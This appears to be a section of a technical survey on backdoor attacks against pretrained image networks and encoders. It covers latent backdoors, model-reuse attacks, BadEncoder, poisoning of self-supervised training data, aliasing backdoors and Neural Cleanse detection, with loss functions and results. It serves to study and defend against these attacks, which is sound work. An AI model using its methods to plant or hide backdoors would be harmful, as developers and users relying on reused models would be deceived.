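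Most other tests of full fine-tuning found that ordinary backdoors fade. In Pang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 72.4% to 30.4%. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) moved a BadNets model from CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, to CIFAR-10. The ASR was 37.8% after one pass through the new data and about 20% after 20 passes (10% would mean the backdoor had no effect). In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), a BadNets backdoor in a classifier of German traffic signs faded slowly during fine-tuning on Belgian ones. Salman and colleagues also found weaker effects with full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, every other architecture they tried resisted the backdoor better than ResNet-18. The 2020 survey by Goldblum and colleagues says full fine-tuning virtually eliminates basic backdoors, which is too strong given the X-ray results.

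Freezing the layers does not guarantee a high ASR either. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023) took a digit classifier with an ASR of 100%, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on clean data. The ASR fell to 57.4% on the same digits, 3.2% on pictures of clothing and 0.25% on a larger set of handwritten characters. The paper concludes that the backdoor does not transfer. But ASR would not count images that the trigger pushed into a class other than the attacker's, as in the worked example. Salman and colleagues counted any new error, and Matsuo and Takemoto picked the class afterwards. These studies probably disagree partly because they counted different things.

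Copying the weights matters a great deal for passing on an ordinary backdoor. In distillation, a developer trains a second network to imitate the first one's outputs without copying its weights. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports using clean images to distill several models backdoored with artificial triggers. Attack success rates fell from near 100% in the originals to almost zero in the imitations.

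## Backdoors aimed at the features inside the frozen layers

An attacker who plants an ordinary backdoor loses control over the model's prediction when the head is replaced. An attacker can keep that control by making the frozen layers produce the features of one particular class for triggered images.

### The latent backdoor

Yao and colleagues built their 2019 attack on this idea. They call it a latent backdoor because its target is a class that the upstream model does not yet have. Suppose an attacker publishes a model that recognises celebrities, with a trigger that produces the features of someone who works at a certain company. The model has no class for this employee, so testing it on its own classes won't reveal the backdoor. Later the company copies the model's layers to build a system that recognises its staff. The developer adds the employee as a class and trains a head that connects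 the employee's features to the employee's name. This completes the backdoor, even though the developer's training images don't contain the trigger. The system then gives the employee's name to anyone who wears the trigger.

To prepare the upstream model, the attacker needs some images of the target and a larger set of similar images of other people or things. The attacker temporarily adds the target as a class, picks an internal layer, and computes a trigger pattern that brings the features at that layer close to the target's. The attacker then adjusts the model's weights to bring them closer still. Finally, the attacker puts the original head back, so the published model has only the classes it is supposed to have.

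The weight adjustment minimises a loss with two terms. For a training image x whose correct class is y, the loss is

loss = ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ × D(h(T(x)), φ)

F(x) is the model's class scores and ℓ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, so the first term keeps the model accurate on clean images. In the second term, h(T(x)) is the list of features the chosen layer produces for the triggered image, and φ is the average list for clean images of the target. D is the mean squared difference between the two lists, and λ sets the second term's weight.

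If the target's average features are (4, 0, 2) and a triggered image of someone else has (1, 3, 2), the differences are 3, 3 and 0, and D is (9 + 9 + 0) ÷ 3 = 6. Training might move the triggered image to (3.9, 0.1, 2), where D is about 0.007. The second term alone would allow a model that gives every image, triggered or not, the features (4, 0, 2). The first term prevents this, because such a model could not tell people apart.

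### Why freezing should preserve it

If the developer freezes every layer up to the one the attacker chose, triggered images still produce the target's features at that layer. Yao and colleagues argue that the layers above must then classify these images as they classify images of the target, however the developer trains them. They conclude that the attack should succeed about as often as the downstream model classifies clean images correctly.

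The features are similar but not identical, so the head may still be able to tell the images apart, and the first part of the argument is not conclusive. Suppose a one-layer head scores the target with the weights (1, −1, 0.5) and another person with (0, 1, 0.5).

| Image | Features | Score, target | Score, other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average image of the target | 4, 0, 2 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Triggered image before the weight adjustment | 1, 3, 2 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
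| Triggered image after it | 3.9, 0.1, 2 | 4.8 | 1.1 |

The remaining mismatch reduces the target's lead only from 4.0 to 3.7. To reject the triggered image, the head would need very large weights in the direction of the mismatch, and training on clean images is unlikely to produce them.

φ is an average and may not match any real photograph. But if a one-layer head assigns each of the averaged feature lists to the target, it must also assign φ to the target, because the target's lead over any other class is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. This is not guaranteed for a head with more layers.

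The remaining assumptions concern the developer. The new task must include the target class, and the developer's pictures of the target must produce roughly the same features as the attacker's. The developer must also freeze enough layers. An attacker can encourage this by recommending which layers to freeze, as honest publishers also do. Yao and colleagues cite tutorials from Google and Facebook that suggest training only the last layer.

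### Results on four tasks

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on digits, traffic signs, faces and irises. They transferred the digit model from the digits 0–4 to 5–9, and the sign model from German signs to US ones. For faces, they started with VGG-Face, a 16-layer network that recognises about 2,600 people, and transferred it to 65 other people. The iris task used the same face network, which the attacker first retrained on the irises of 480 people outside the new task.

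| New task | Classes | Frozen layers | Target images | ASR | ASR with one target image | Clean accuracy (with a clean upstream model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5 | 3 of 4 | 45 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% (96.0%) |
| Traffic signs | 17 | 6 of 8 | 50 | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% (84.7%) |
| Faces | 65 | 14 of 16 | 45 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% (97.4%) |
| Irises | 520 | 15 of 16 | 3 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% (90.4%) |

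The triggered images came from the attacker's side of each task. On the digit task, for instance, they showed the digits 0–4, for which the downstream model had no classes. With only five classes, a useless trigger would score about 20% by chance, so the single-image result of 46.6% is weaker than it looks. On the face and iris tasks, chance would account for less than 2%.

On three of the four tasks, the ASR was well above the clean accuracy, so the estimate that it would about equal the clean accuracy was too low. This may be because training pulls the features of triggered images towards the target's average, while real photographs of the target vary and some resemble another class.

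Yao and colleagues describe the clean accuracy as comparable to that of a model built from clean layers, which is true of three tasks, but on faces the error rate more than tripled, from 2.6% to 8.2%. A developer who also tried a clean copy of the network would probably notice. Without that comparison, 91.8% accuracy might seem reasonable for recognizing 65 people. Tying the trigger to layer 15 instead of layer 14 raised accuracy to 94.0%, but the attack then works only if the developer freezes 15 layers.

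In these tests, the attacker's pictures of the target came from the same collection as the developer's, but further tests used different sources. For a US stop sign, the attacker took smartphone photographs on the street, and the ASR was 100%. For irises, the attacker cropped the eyes out of five online headshots, while the developer used 160 smartphone pictures of eight volunteers. The ASR was 90.8%. For politicians, the attacker used ten low-resolution headshots and the developer used frames from online videos, and the ASR was 99.8%. With a single picture of the target, the ASR fell to 67.1% for the stop sign, 77.1% for irises and 90.0% for politicians. Although the attacker's pictures came from realistic sources, Yao and colleagues do not report photographing a physical trigger on a sign or a face, so the tests do not account for how the trigger would look to a camera.

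An attacker who doesn't know which class will matter can plant several backdoors at once. Yao and colleagues imagine an attacker who targets several presidential candidates and waits for one to win. The attack success rate stayed close to 100% with up to three politicians as targets and was still 60% with nine.

### Four defences against the latent backdoor

Yao and colleagues tried four defences on the face task. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger for each class. It cannot examine a class that the upstream model lacks, and on the downstream model it produced a pattern very different from the real trigger. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that contribute little on clean images and then retrains the model. It began to lower the ASR once it had removed a quarter of the neurons, but clean accuracy eventually fell below 11.5%.

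They also tried blurring every image before classifying it. Random patterns had worked as triggers less than 20% of the time on the traffic-sign task, which suggested that small changes to the computed pattern might disable it. Blurring reduced the ASR faster than it reduced clean accuracy, but by the time the ASR was below 20%, clean accuracy was below 65%.

Fine-tuning more layers was the only defence that worked. The attacker had tied the trigger to layer 14 of 16, and the team varied how many layers the developer froze, from none to 15. The ASR fell to 0% once the developer fine-tuned any layer before layer 14. But according to the slides for the conference version, *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, fine-tuning layer 14 itself is enough.

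This result fits how the attack works. The attacker matched the features of triggered images to the target's features under a particular set of weights. If those weights change, both sets of features change too. The developer's training data include pictures of the target, so training keeps those recognisable. But the data contain no triggered images, so nothing in training keeps their features matched to the target's.

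Fine-tuning more layers as a defence lowered clean accuracy when the set of training images was fixed. Yao and colleagues therefore suggest working out the earliest layer an attacker could realistically use, perhaps by simulating the attack on the downloaded model, and fine-tuning from there. In their tests, the attack had to target either the last convolutional layer or the first fully connected one. At earlier layers, the attacker has too many output values to match. The convolutional layers of VGG-Face end in about 25,000 outputs, whereas layer 14 has 4,096. They expect that an attacker with much more data and computing power could target an earlier layer, which would force the developer to fine-tune more of the network.

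Layer 14 is the first fully connected layer of VGG-Face, above all 13 convolutional layers. A developer who copied only the convolutional layers and trained new layers above them, as Gu and colleagues did with traffic signs, would discard layer 14 and probably disable this backdoor. Copying only the convolutional layers would not help on the traffic-sign task, where the attacker used the last convolutional layer.

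In 2026, Jin and colleagues repeated the latent attack on a ResNet-50, then fine-tuned every layer on aerial photographs in 45 classes. The attack success rate was 2.26%, almost exactly the one in 45 (2.22%) expected from a trigger with no effect.

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a collapse. It proves that fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean data brings its weights within any chosen distance ε of the best clean model's weights, in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it has a single lowest point and curves upwards in every direction. Deep networks do not meet this condition. For example, if a trigger feature is zero on all clean images, changing the weights applied to it does not change the loss on clean data. The theorem therefore does not guarantee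 that fine-tuning will remove a backdoor from a real network.

### Attacks on individual images

An earlier attack survived full fine-tuning, but its target was much narrower. In *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) altered feature extractors so that the finished system would misclassify one image the attacker had chosen in advance. For instance, an attacker might want a skin-cancer system to misread one patient's picture, or a face-recognition system to mistake the attacker's photograph for someone else's. The attacker adds no pattern to the image, so Ji and colleagues class the attack as a special kind of targeted poisoning. A scanner that looks for a pattern with the same effect on many images would not detect it.

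The attacker needs the chosen image and one reference image from the desired class. They work out which features matter most for each image, then change a small share of the weights to move the chosen image's features towards the reference's while affecting other images as little as possible. They do not need to know the new head, the developer's training data, or whether the developer will freeze the copied layers.

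To see how many systems might be exposed, Ji and colleagues searched GitHub for machine-learning projects that were active in 2016. Of the 16,167 repositories they found, 2,220 (13.7%) used at least one of five popular families of convolutional image-recognition networks. VGG was the most common, with 931 repositories. The team does not explain how it separated projects that copied pretrained weights from those that used only a network's design, so the share that reused weights may be lower.

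Their skin-cancer test used an Inception v3 network with ImageNet weights. The developer added a new head and fine-tuned the whole system on 80% of a set of 3,239 skin images in three disease categories. With a clean extractor, the system was 77.2% accurate. They tried the attack on 100 images that the clean system classified correctly, and the compromised system put 98% of them in the category the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy changed by only 0.3 percentage points on skin images and 0.1 on ImageNet, which a developer could easily attribute to the randomness of training.

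Longer training did not protect the developer, since the attack's success rate settled at around 96% after 400 passes through the data. The choice of head made more difference, with success rates of 99% when the head had an additional fully connected layer and 80% when it had an additional convolutional layer. Still, 73% of the altered extractors worked with every head the team tried. When the attacker picked ten images at once and needed all ten misclassified, the attack succeeded 90% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by 1.2 points.

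Ji and colleagues also made ten noisy versions of each chosen image. If the attack had worked on the original, it worked on all ten noisy versions too. But they put most of the noise in parts of the image that had little effect on its class. The test doesn't show whether the attack would still work if a doctor photographed the same patch of skin again in different light or from another angle. An attacker who cannot supply the exact image would need the attack to work despite such changes.

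The attack gave similar results on other systems. It succeeded 97% of the time on a face system covering 500 people. In a steering system that combined three cameras, the team altered only the network for the centre camera. The squared error of the steering angle was 0.22 on the chosen scenes, compared with an average of 0.018 for the clean system.

Adding random noise to the extractor's weights was a poor defence. With noise of up to 2.5% of the average weight, 88% of attacks on the skin-cancer system still succeeded, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by 7.5 points.

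### Why fine-tuning stops one attack and not the other

When the developer fine-tuned enough layers, the latent backdoor's ASR was 0%, while Ji and colleagues' attack succeeded in 97% of cases. The choice of network does not explain this difference, because both teams attacked a 16-layer VGG network trained to recognise faces.

The percentages measure different things. Yao and colleagues planted a backdoor and counted how many triggered images it affected. All those images depended on the same trigger, so the attack failed on all of them once fine-tuning broke the link between the trigger and the target. Ji and colleagues altered a new extractor for each chosen image and counted how many of these attacks worked.

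A latent backdoor has to give pictures of many different people the features of one person, whereas Ji and colleagues' attack has to move a single image across the boundary between two classes. Their attack can still succeed if fine-tuning weakens its effect, as long as the image ends up on the wrong side of the boundary.

The attack lasts even though the training data contain other images from the chosen image's true class, which might be expected to correct the mistake. Ji and colleagues argue that large networks have enough capacity to memorise a single image without changing how they treat others. They tested this by removing half the filters from the face network, which lowered the attack's success rate by 28%. But clean accuracy also dropped by 13.3%, so the smaller network may just have been worse at everything.

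The attack's success also depends on which layer is altered. In a speech-recognition system, Ji and colleagues changed one layer at a time and then fine-tuned the whole system. Changes in the extractor's last layer faded during fine-tuning, while changes near the input rarely worked and reduced accuracy. The attack worked best on a layer in between. The latent backdoor's failure fits this pattern, since layer 14 of 16 is close to the output, but results from a speech network may not carry over to images.

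A backdoor planted by editing weights by hand, instead of by training on triggered images, can still disappear during fine-tuning. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* tests one such "handcrafted" backdoor. It disappeared after one pass of fine-tuning from German to Belgian traffic signs, faster than the BadNets backdoor in the same test.

Neither team tested the other's attack, and different training settings could explain part of the gap between their results. Full fine-tuning protects well against the latent backdoor as Yao and colleagues built it, but Ji and colleagues' results show that it is not a general safeguard. Jin and colleagues have since designed a trigger-based attack specifically to survive full fine-tuning.

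### Choosing neurons that withstand pruning

A developer who prefers to keep the copied layers frozen might try pruning instead. Pruning removes the neurons that respond least to clean images, so it can disable a backdoor that relies on them. Fine-tuning on clean images barely changes those neurons, but it does change the active ones that pruning leaves in place. In *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020) looked for neurons that would escape both methods.

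The researchers ranked neurons by their average activity on clean images and chose ones with low activity, though not so low that pruning would remove them early. They checked that retraining on clean images changed these neurons little. They trained the backdoor into a network that they had already pruned, then put the missing neurons back, so that a defender's pruning would mostly remove neurons the backdoor did not need. They also shaped the trigger to get past an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal images and can flag an input that it reproduces badly. The attack assumes that the attacker knows which layers the developer freezes.

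On a VGG-16 face model, the full attack had an ASR of 95.4% on images from the original dataset. With randomly chosen neurons, the ASR fell to 48.2%. Without the preparation for pruning, it was 31.5% when the defender pruned the network. Without the specially shaped trigger, the autoencoder stopped the attack completely. The full attack reduced the model's clean accuracy by 1.7%, to 74.1%.

Wang and colleagues then pruned the face model step by step. Against a version of the attack without neuron selection or preparation for pruning, this defence cut the ASR to 10% with a 5% loss of clean accuracy. Against the full attack, the ASR approached zero only after the defender had removed more than 86% of the neurons, by which point clean accuracy was below 20%, making the model useless.

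Pruning therefore looked effective until the attacker planned for it. A defence tested only against older attacks may fail in the same way. However, the comparison favours the attacker, because Wang and colleagues designed the attack around defences they already knew, and a developer could use a different defence.

Wang and colleagues found that the attack worked better with partial fine-tuning than with full fine-tuning. In one setting, the ASR was over 80% with partial fine-tuning and about 40% with full fine-tuning. But the study is less informative about full fine-tuning because its descriptions of the two conditions contradict each other, so it is hard to be sure which layers changed in each.

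## Backdoored feature extractors that serve many tasks

To plant a latent backdoor, an attacker temporarily adds the target class to the upstream model and trains on labelled images. But many of the encoders that developers now reuse as feature extractors learned from unlabelled images, without any classes, and their publishers release them without a head. An attacker can backdoor these encoders too, and one altered encoder can affect downstream models for several different tasks.

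### A reference image instead of a target class

SimCLR, a common way to train an encoder without labels, makes two versions of each training image by randomly cropping it, blurring it or changing its colours. Training adjusts the weights so that the two versions of an image get similar features and versions of different images get dissimilar ones. Labels such as "truck" are used only later, when a developer trains a head on labelled pictures, so an attacker has no label to attach to triggered images while the encoder is being trained.

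*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) uses a reference image in place of the label. The attacker finds a photograph online, such as one of a truck, and retrains a clean encoder so that any image with the trigger gets almost the same features as that photograph. If the developer's head classifies the photograph as a truck, it will probably classify the triggered images as trucks too. The attacker needs some unlabelled images for the retraining, but none of the developer's data.

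The retraining minimises this loss, averaged over the unlabelled images x:

loss = −s(f′(T(x)), f′(r)) − λ₁ × s(f′(r), f(r)) − λ₂ × s(f′(x), f(x))

Here f is the clean encoder, f′ is the altered one, r is the reference image, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The function s is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features are proportional. In the earlier example with target features (4, 0, 2), the attack changes the triggered image's features from (1, 3, 2) to (3.9, 0.1, 2), which raises their similarity to the target from 0.48 to above 0.999.

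The first term pulls the features of triggered images towards those of the reference image, the second keeps the reference image's features where the clean encoder put them, and the third keeps the features of ordinary images unchanged. Jia and colleagues removed each term in turn. The ASR was 99.7% with all three terms, 9.5% without the first, and 59.2% without the second. Without the third, clean accuracy fell from 76% to 50% and the ASR fell to 9.1%, because the resulting classifier no longer recognised the reference image.

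### Results on ResNet encoders

Jia and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 encoder on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and planted backdoors in it. They also attacked a public ResNet-50 encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet. The trigger was a white square in the corner, covering about 10% of each CIFAR-10 image and 5% of the larger images used with the ResNet-50. They then froze the encoders and trained new heads on clean data.

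| Encoder | New task | ASR | ASR with a clean encoder | Clean accuracy (with a clean encoder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Traffic signs | 98.6% | 2.8% | 82.3% (81.8%) |
| ResNet-18 | House numbers | 99.1% | 37.5% | 69.3% (58.5%) |
| ResNet-18 | Everyday objects | 99.7% | 10.4% | 76.2% (76.1%) |
| Google's encoder | Traffic signs | 98.9% | 5.5% | 78.4% (76.5%) |
| Google's encoder | House numbers | 99.9% | 32.3% | 73.8% (72.6%) |
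| Google's encoder | Everyday objects | 100.0% | 10.2% | 95.7% (95.7%) |

The clean encoders' attack success rate on house numbers is high because the target, the digit 1, is the most common class. The backdoored ResNet-18 was almost 11 points more accurate on that task than the clean one, so a developer comparing the two would have preferred it.

One encoder can carry several backdoors. When squares of three different colours were used as triggers, each for a different task, the attack success rate (ASR) was 93.4% on traffic signs and 100% on the other two tasks. The attacker does not need the original training images. When Jia and colleagues backdoored the ResNet-18 using 10,000 photographs of food, the ASR was still between 84.8% and 98.2%.

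The BadEncoder paper also compared its method with the latent backdoor, which never exceeded 24.2% on these tasks. But it gave the latent backdoor only one picture of the target, whereas Yao and colleagues had used about 45 to 50 in three of their four main tests. The comparison shows that BadEncoder needs fewer pictures, but it doesn't show which attack is stronger when the attacker has many.

The attack also worked on CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP can classify images without a trained head by comparing an image's features with those of phrases such as "A photo of a truck". The ASR was at least 99.8% in this mode, where the developer does no training that might disturb the backdoor.

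These results depend on the head classifying the reference image correctly, and Jia and colleagues chose images for which it did. With two other photographs of trucks, which the head misclassified, the ASR was 11.6% and 0.2%. Using all three photographs together brought it back to 99.2%, so an attacker can guard against a bad choice by collecting several.

If none of the developer's classes resembles a truck, the attacker cannot choose which class the triggered images end up in, but the head will probably still put most of them in the same one because their features are nearly identical.

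### Poisoning the unlabelled images

BadEncoder alters a finished encoder, so it threatens only developers who download the attacker's copy. An attacker can also poison the images an encoder learns from. Publishers may collect hundreds of millions of images from the web, too many to inspect, so an attacker can post altered images and wait for a publisher to collect them. The backdoor could then end up in an honest publisher's official release.

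In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) tested this on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They pasted a coloured square on half the images of one class, about 650 pictures or 0.5% of the training set. They trained encoders without labels, froze them, and fitted a linear head using 1% of the images with clean labels. They then pasted the square on all 5,000 test images and counted how many from the other 99 classes the model assigned to the poisoned class. The table gives averages over ten choices of class and square.

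| Training method | Wrongly assigned, clean encoder | Wrongly assigned, poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 |
| MSF | 13 | 830 |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 |

Even with BYOL, the trigger moved only 29% of the 4,950 eligible images into the target class, far below BadEncoder's success rates. The number varied by target class, from 289 images for vacuum cleaners to 3,682 for gas masks.

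Like SimCLR, MoCo v2, MSF and BYOL train an encoder to produce similar features for two versions of the same image. Saha and colleagues suggest that the square gives the encoder an easy way to match the versions because it looks much the same in both. If the square appears only on Rottweilers, for example, the encoder learns to associate it with Rottweilers. When they put the square in only one of the two versions, the count for MoCo v2 fell from 461 to 52, which fits this explanation. Poisoning barely affected Jigsaw and RotNet, which learn by reordering pieces of an image and predicting its rotation, respectively. But they reached only about 20% accuracy, against 50% to 62% for MoCo v2, MSF and BYOL, so switching to them as a defence would greatly reduce accuracy.

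The number of poisoned images matters too. With MoCo v2, poisoning 1% of the training set raised the count to 1,683, while poisoning 0.05% had almost no effect. On the full ImageNet, Saha and colleagues poisoned every Rottweiler picture, 0.1% of the set, and the count rose from 52 to 1,013, about 2% of the test images. Many other triggered images were classified as similar breeds such as Doberman, so the attacker had moved them towards dogs in general more than towards Rottweilers.

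Later poisoning attacks do better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, cite success rates of 61.9% and 84.6% for two of them on CIFAR-10. They add that such attacks work well only if the developer's images resemble the ones the encoder learned from. An attacker must also choose which images to poison, and *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024) proposes automatic ways to do this without labels, such as clustering.

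### From classification to object detection

In all of these tests the developer built a classifier, but feature extractors are just as useful in object detectors and in segmentation models, which mark the pixels that belong to each object. In *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a backdoor planted through classification still works in these models. They trained backdoored ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet, froze the copied layers, and built detectors on top. An attack succeeded if the detector drew a box around the trigger and labelled it "banana".

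Seven standard types of backdoor mostly failed this test. Their ASR was between 82% and 100% in the original classifiers but below 2% in the detectors, except for one version that reached 9.4%. Liu and colleagues argue that a classifier learns to react to the trigger together with the image around it, whereas a detector has to assess the trigger as a separate object.

They therefore put the trigger alone on a white background and trained the classifier to label it a banana. They also gave the trigger the colours and texture of bananas, since classifiers and detectors both use texture. With 1,300 such images, 0.1% of the training set, the attack success rate (ASR) in the detector was 88.2%, compared with 20.4% when they pasted the same trigger onto ordinary photographs. On COCO, the ASR for four target classes was 87% to 99% in detection and 89% to nearly 100% in segmentation.

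A pattern with the texture of bananas might look like a banana to any detector, and the main results don't include a test of these triggers on a clean one. In a smaller test with a vision transformer, the clean detector reacted to the trigger 0.7% of the time and the backdoored one 52.9%, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the effect in that test. The four target classes (banana, umbrella, orange and zebra) appear in both ImageNet and COCO, so the results show the backdoor carrying over to a new kind of task but not to new classes.

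The backdoors transferred less well in harder conditions. In two systems that locate cars in three dimensions from road photographs, the ASR was 11.9% and 10.4%. Liu and colleagues also attacked a Google encoder trained on unlabelled images, and their backdoor had an ASR of 37.6% in a COCO detector. BadEncoder's ASR was 0.4% in the same detector, although it had been 73.7% in classification. When the developer fine-tuned the later layers of the ResNet-50, the ASR fell from 88.2% to below 20% within six passes through the data. Jin and colleagues do not claim that their attack transfers to unrelated tasks.

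### The aliasing backdoor

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Aliasing Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, edited a network's first layer instead of training the network to react to a trigger. The edit lets an attacker later compute a trigger for almost any image and any class.

ResNets and many other networks begin with a strided convolution, which moves its filter two or more pixels at a time to produce a smaller output. Skipping positions can cause aliasing, in which fine detail turns into a false coarse pattern. Here are two rows of eight pixels, reduced by keeping every second value:

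```
plain row     5 5 5 5 5 5 5 5   ->   5 5 5 5
altered row   9 5 1 5 9 5 1 5   ->   9 1 9 1
```

Half the pixels in the altered row are still 5, but none remain in the reduced row. Someone who knows which positions are kept can control the result by changing only those. Averaging each pair of neighbours before reducing the row would weaken the false pattern to 7 3 7 3, but most networks have no such smoothing step.

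A convolutional filter mixes neighbouring pixels, which limits this kind of control, so the attacker edits the filter to rely on fewer of them. A one-row filter with weights (1, 2, 1) might become (3, 0, 1), as if the middle pixel were a copy of the left one. On a smooth stretch of image such as 10, 10, 10, both filters give 40, so the edit does little harm on ordinary photographs. Editing a ResNet-18 this way took 14 seconds and needed no data from the developer's task.

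Once the downstream model is in use, the attacker takes a picture of the desired class, such as a cat, and adjusts a picture of a dog until the edited first layer gives nearly the same output for both. The later layers will then probably classify the dog as a cat. The attack needs only the first layer to stay roughly unchanged, and fine-tuning usually changes early layers little. After full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 98.9% of the time, while the success rate fell to 23.5% for a BadNets backdoor and 24.3% for a latent backdoor.

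The method resembles an adversarial attack because the attacker computes a new alteration for each image. To test this, Wei and colleagues ran the same computation against an unedited network, where it succeeded 31.9% of the time. The edit therefore accounts for about two thirds of the success rate.

The attack was less effective on a ResNet-50 with larger images. Over four tasks, it succeeded 77% to 83% of the time with frozen layers and 70% to 88% with full fine-tuning, below the "over 95%" in the paper's abstract. The edit lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 to 2.0 points. The image alterations were also fairly heavy, since models built from a clean ResNet-50 assigned the altered images to their original class only 65% to 77% of the time.

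Smoothing every incoming image as a defence cut the attack's success rate on a vision transformer to below 10%, but attackers who accounted for the smoothing when they computed their alterations raised the rate back above 80%.

### Invisible triggers and newer encoders

A white square is easy for a person to spot. Less visible triggers, such as slight warps or colour filters, work well on ordinary classifiers but poorly on encoders trained without labels. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training method, because an encoder that has learned to give an image and a recoloured copy the same features can hardly treat recolouring as a trigger. They searched for faint changes unlike those used in training and achieved an average attack success rate of 99.1%.

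Recent attacks often target vision transformers, which also supply features to systems that describe images or answer questions about them. Developers often keep these encoders frozen. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, planted backdoors in such encoders, including CLIP. Their trigger is faint noise that gives any picture the features of a target image, so the system describes the wrong scene in fluent sentences. These systems can use more than 40,000 numbers per image where a classifier might use 512, which makes the features harder to imitate, but the attack success rate was still over 99%. Two poisoning attacks failed at the same task, and the better one raised the average similarity to the target image only from 0.232 to 0.265.

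An attacker may have to change much of a large encoder. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) uses a concept that appears in the picture as the trigger. The attack success rate came close to 100% only when the attacker retrained more than six of the last layers.

In 2026, researchers still treat backdoored encoders as an open problem. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) tests a filter for incoming images against BadEncoder and the attack by Liu and Zhang. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) look for images on which a suspect encoder disagrees with trusted ones. DECREE, a detector made for encoders, works without classes by searching for a small pattern that gives many different images similar features. Liu and Zhang found BadEncoder easy to detect this way, and trained their own backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger.

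## Detecting a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger

A developer who downloads a network does not know the attacker's trigger, but can use the network's weights to search for a pattern that acts like one. This search, called trigger inversion, starts from a random pattern and adjusts its pixels step by step, much as training adjusts weights, until the pattern produces backdoor behaviour. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known version, and many later methods extend it or try to overcome its limits.

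### The smallest trigger for each class

A pattern usually has to cover a large part of each image to make a clean network classify every image as a stop sign. If the network has a backdoor that targets stop signs, the attacker's small sticker is enough. The smallest pattern that works for the target class is therefore no larger than the real trigger, and it should be much smaller than the patterns needed for other classes.

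Neural Cleanse treats each class in turn as the possible target t. It searches for a pattern Δ, which has a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

Mask values run from 0 (keep the original pixel) to 1 (replace it completely). If a pixel's value is 100, the pattern's is 255 and the mask's is 0.2, the altered pixel is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131. A typical patch trigger uses only 0s and 1s, but the search needs the values in between to make small adjustments.

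The search minimises this loss over a set of clean images:

loss = ℓ(t, F(x′)) + λ × |m|

The first term is high when the network does not assign the altered images to t. In the second term, |m| is the sum of all the mask values, so a solid 4×4 square has a size of 16. A larger λ favours smaller masks, and the method adjusts λ during the search so that the network still assigns more than 99% of the altered images to t. Repeating the search for every class gives one mask size per class.

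### The outlier score

The defender then has to decide whether any mask is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse measures how far each size is from the median and divides by the median deviation, which is the median of all those distances:

score = |size − median| ÷ (1.4826 × median deviation)

The constant 1.4826 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2. Suppose a network with ten classes gives these results:

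| Class | Mask size | Distance from median | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 102 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 98 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 110 | 11 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 105 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 92 | 7 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 108 | 9 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 97 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 25 | 74 | 10.0 |

The two middle sizes are 98 and 100, so the median is 99. The median distance from 99 is 5, so class 10's score is 74 ÷ (1.4826 × 5), or about 10.

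The ordinary mean and standard deviation would work less well. They would give class 10 a score of only 2.9, because its own tiny mask pulls the mean down and inflates the standard deviation. With ten classes, no score calculated this way can exceed 3.

### Results on six backdoored networks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored networks and a clean version of each. Four had BadNets backdoors. The other two were published face-recognition networks whose attackers had computed the trigger to excite particular neurons. Every backdoored network had a class that scored above 3, and no clean network had one above 2. The reconstructed triggers had an ASR of more than 97.5%.

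| Network | Classes | Size of real trigger | Size of reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces (VGG-Face, square trigger) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces (VGG-Face, watermark trigger) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

The reconstructed triggers are smaller than the real ones because a network may learn only part of a trigger, and the search removes unnecessary pixels. In the first four networks, the reconstructions appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the originals. In the last two, they looked different and appeared elsewhere in the image. Neural Cleanse can therefore identify the target class without showing what the attacker's trigger looks like.

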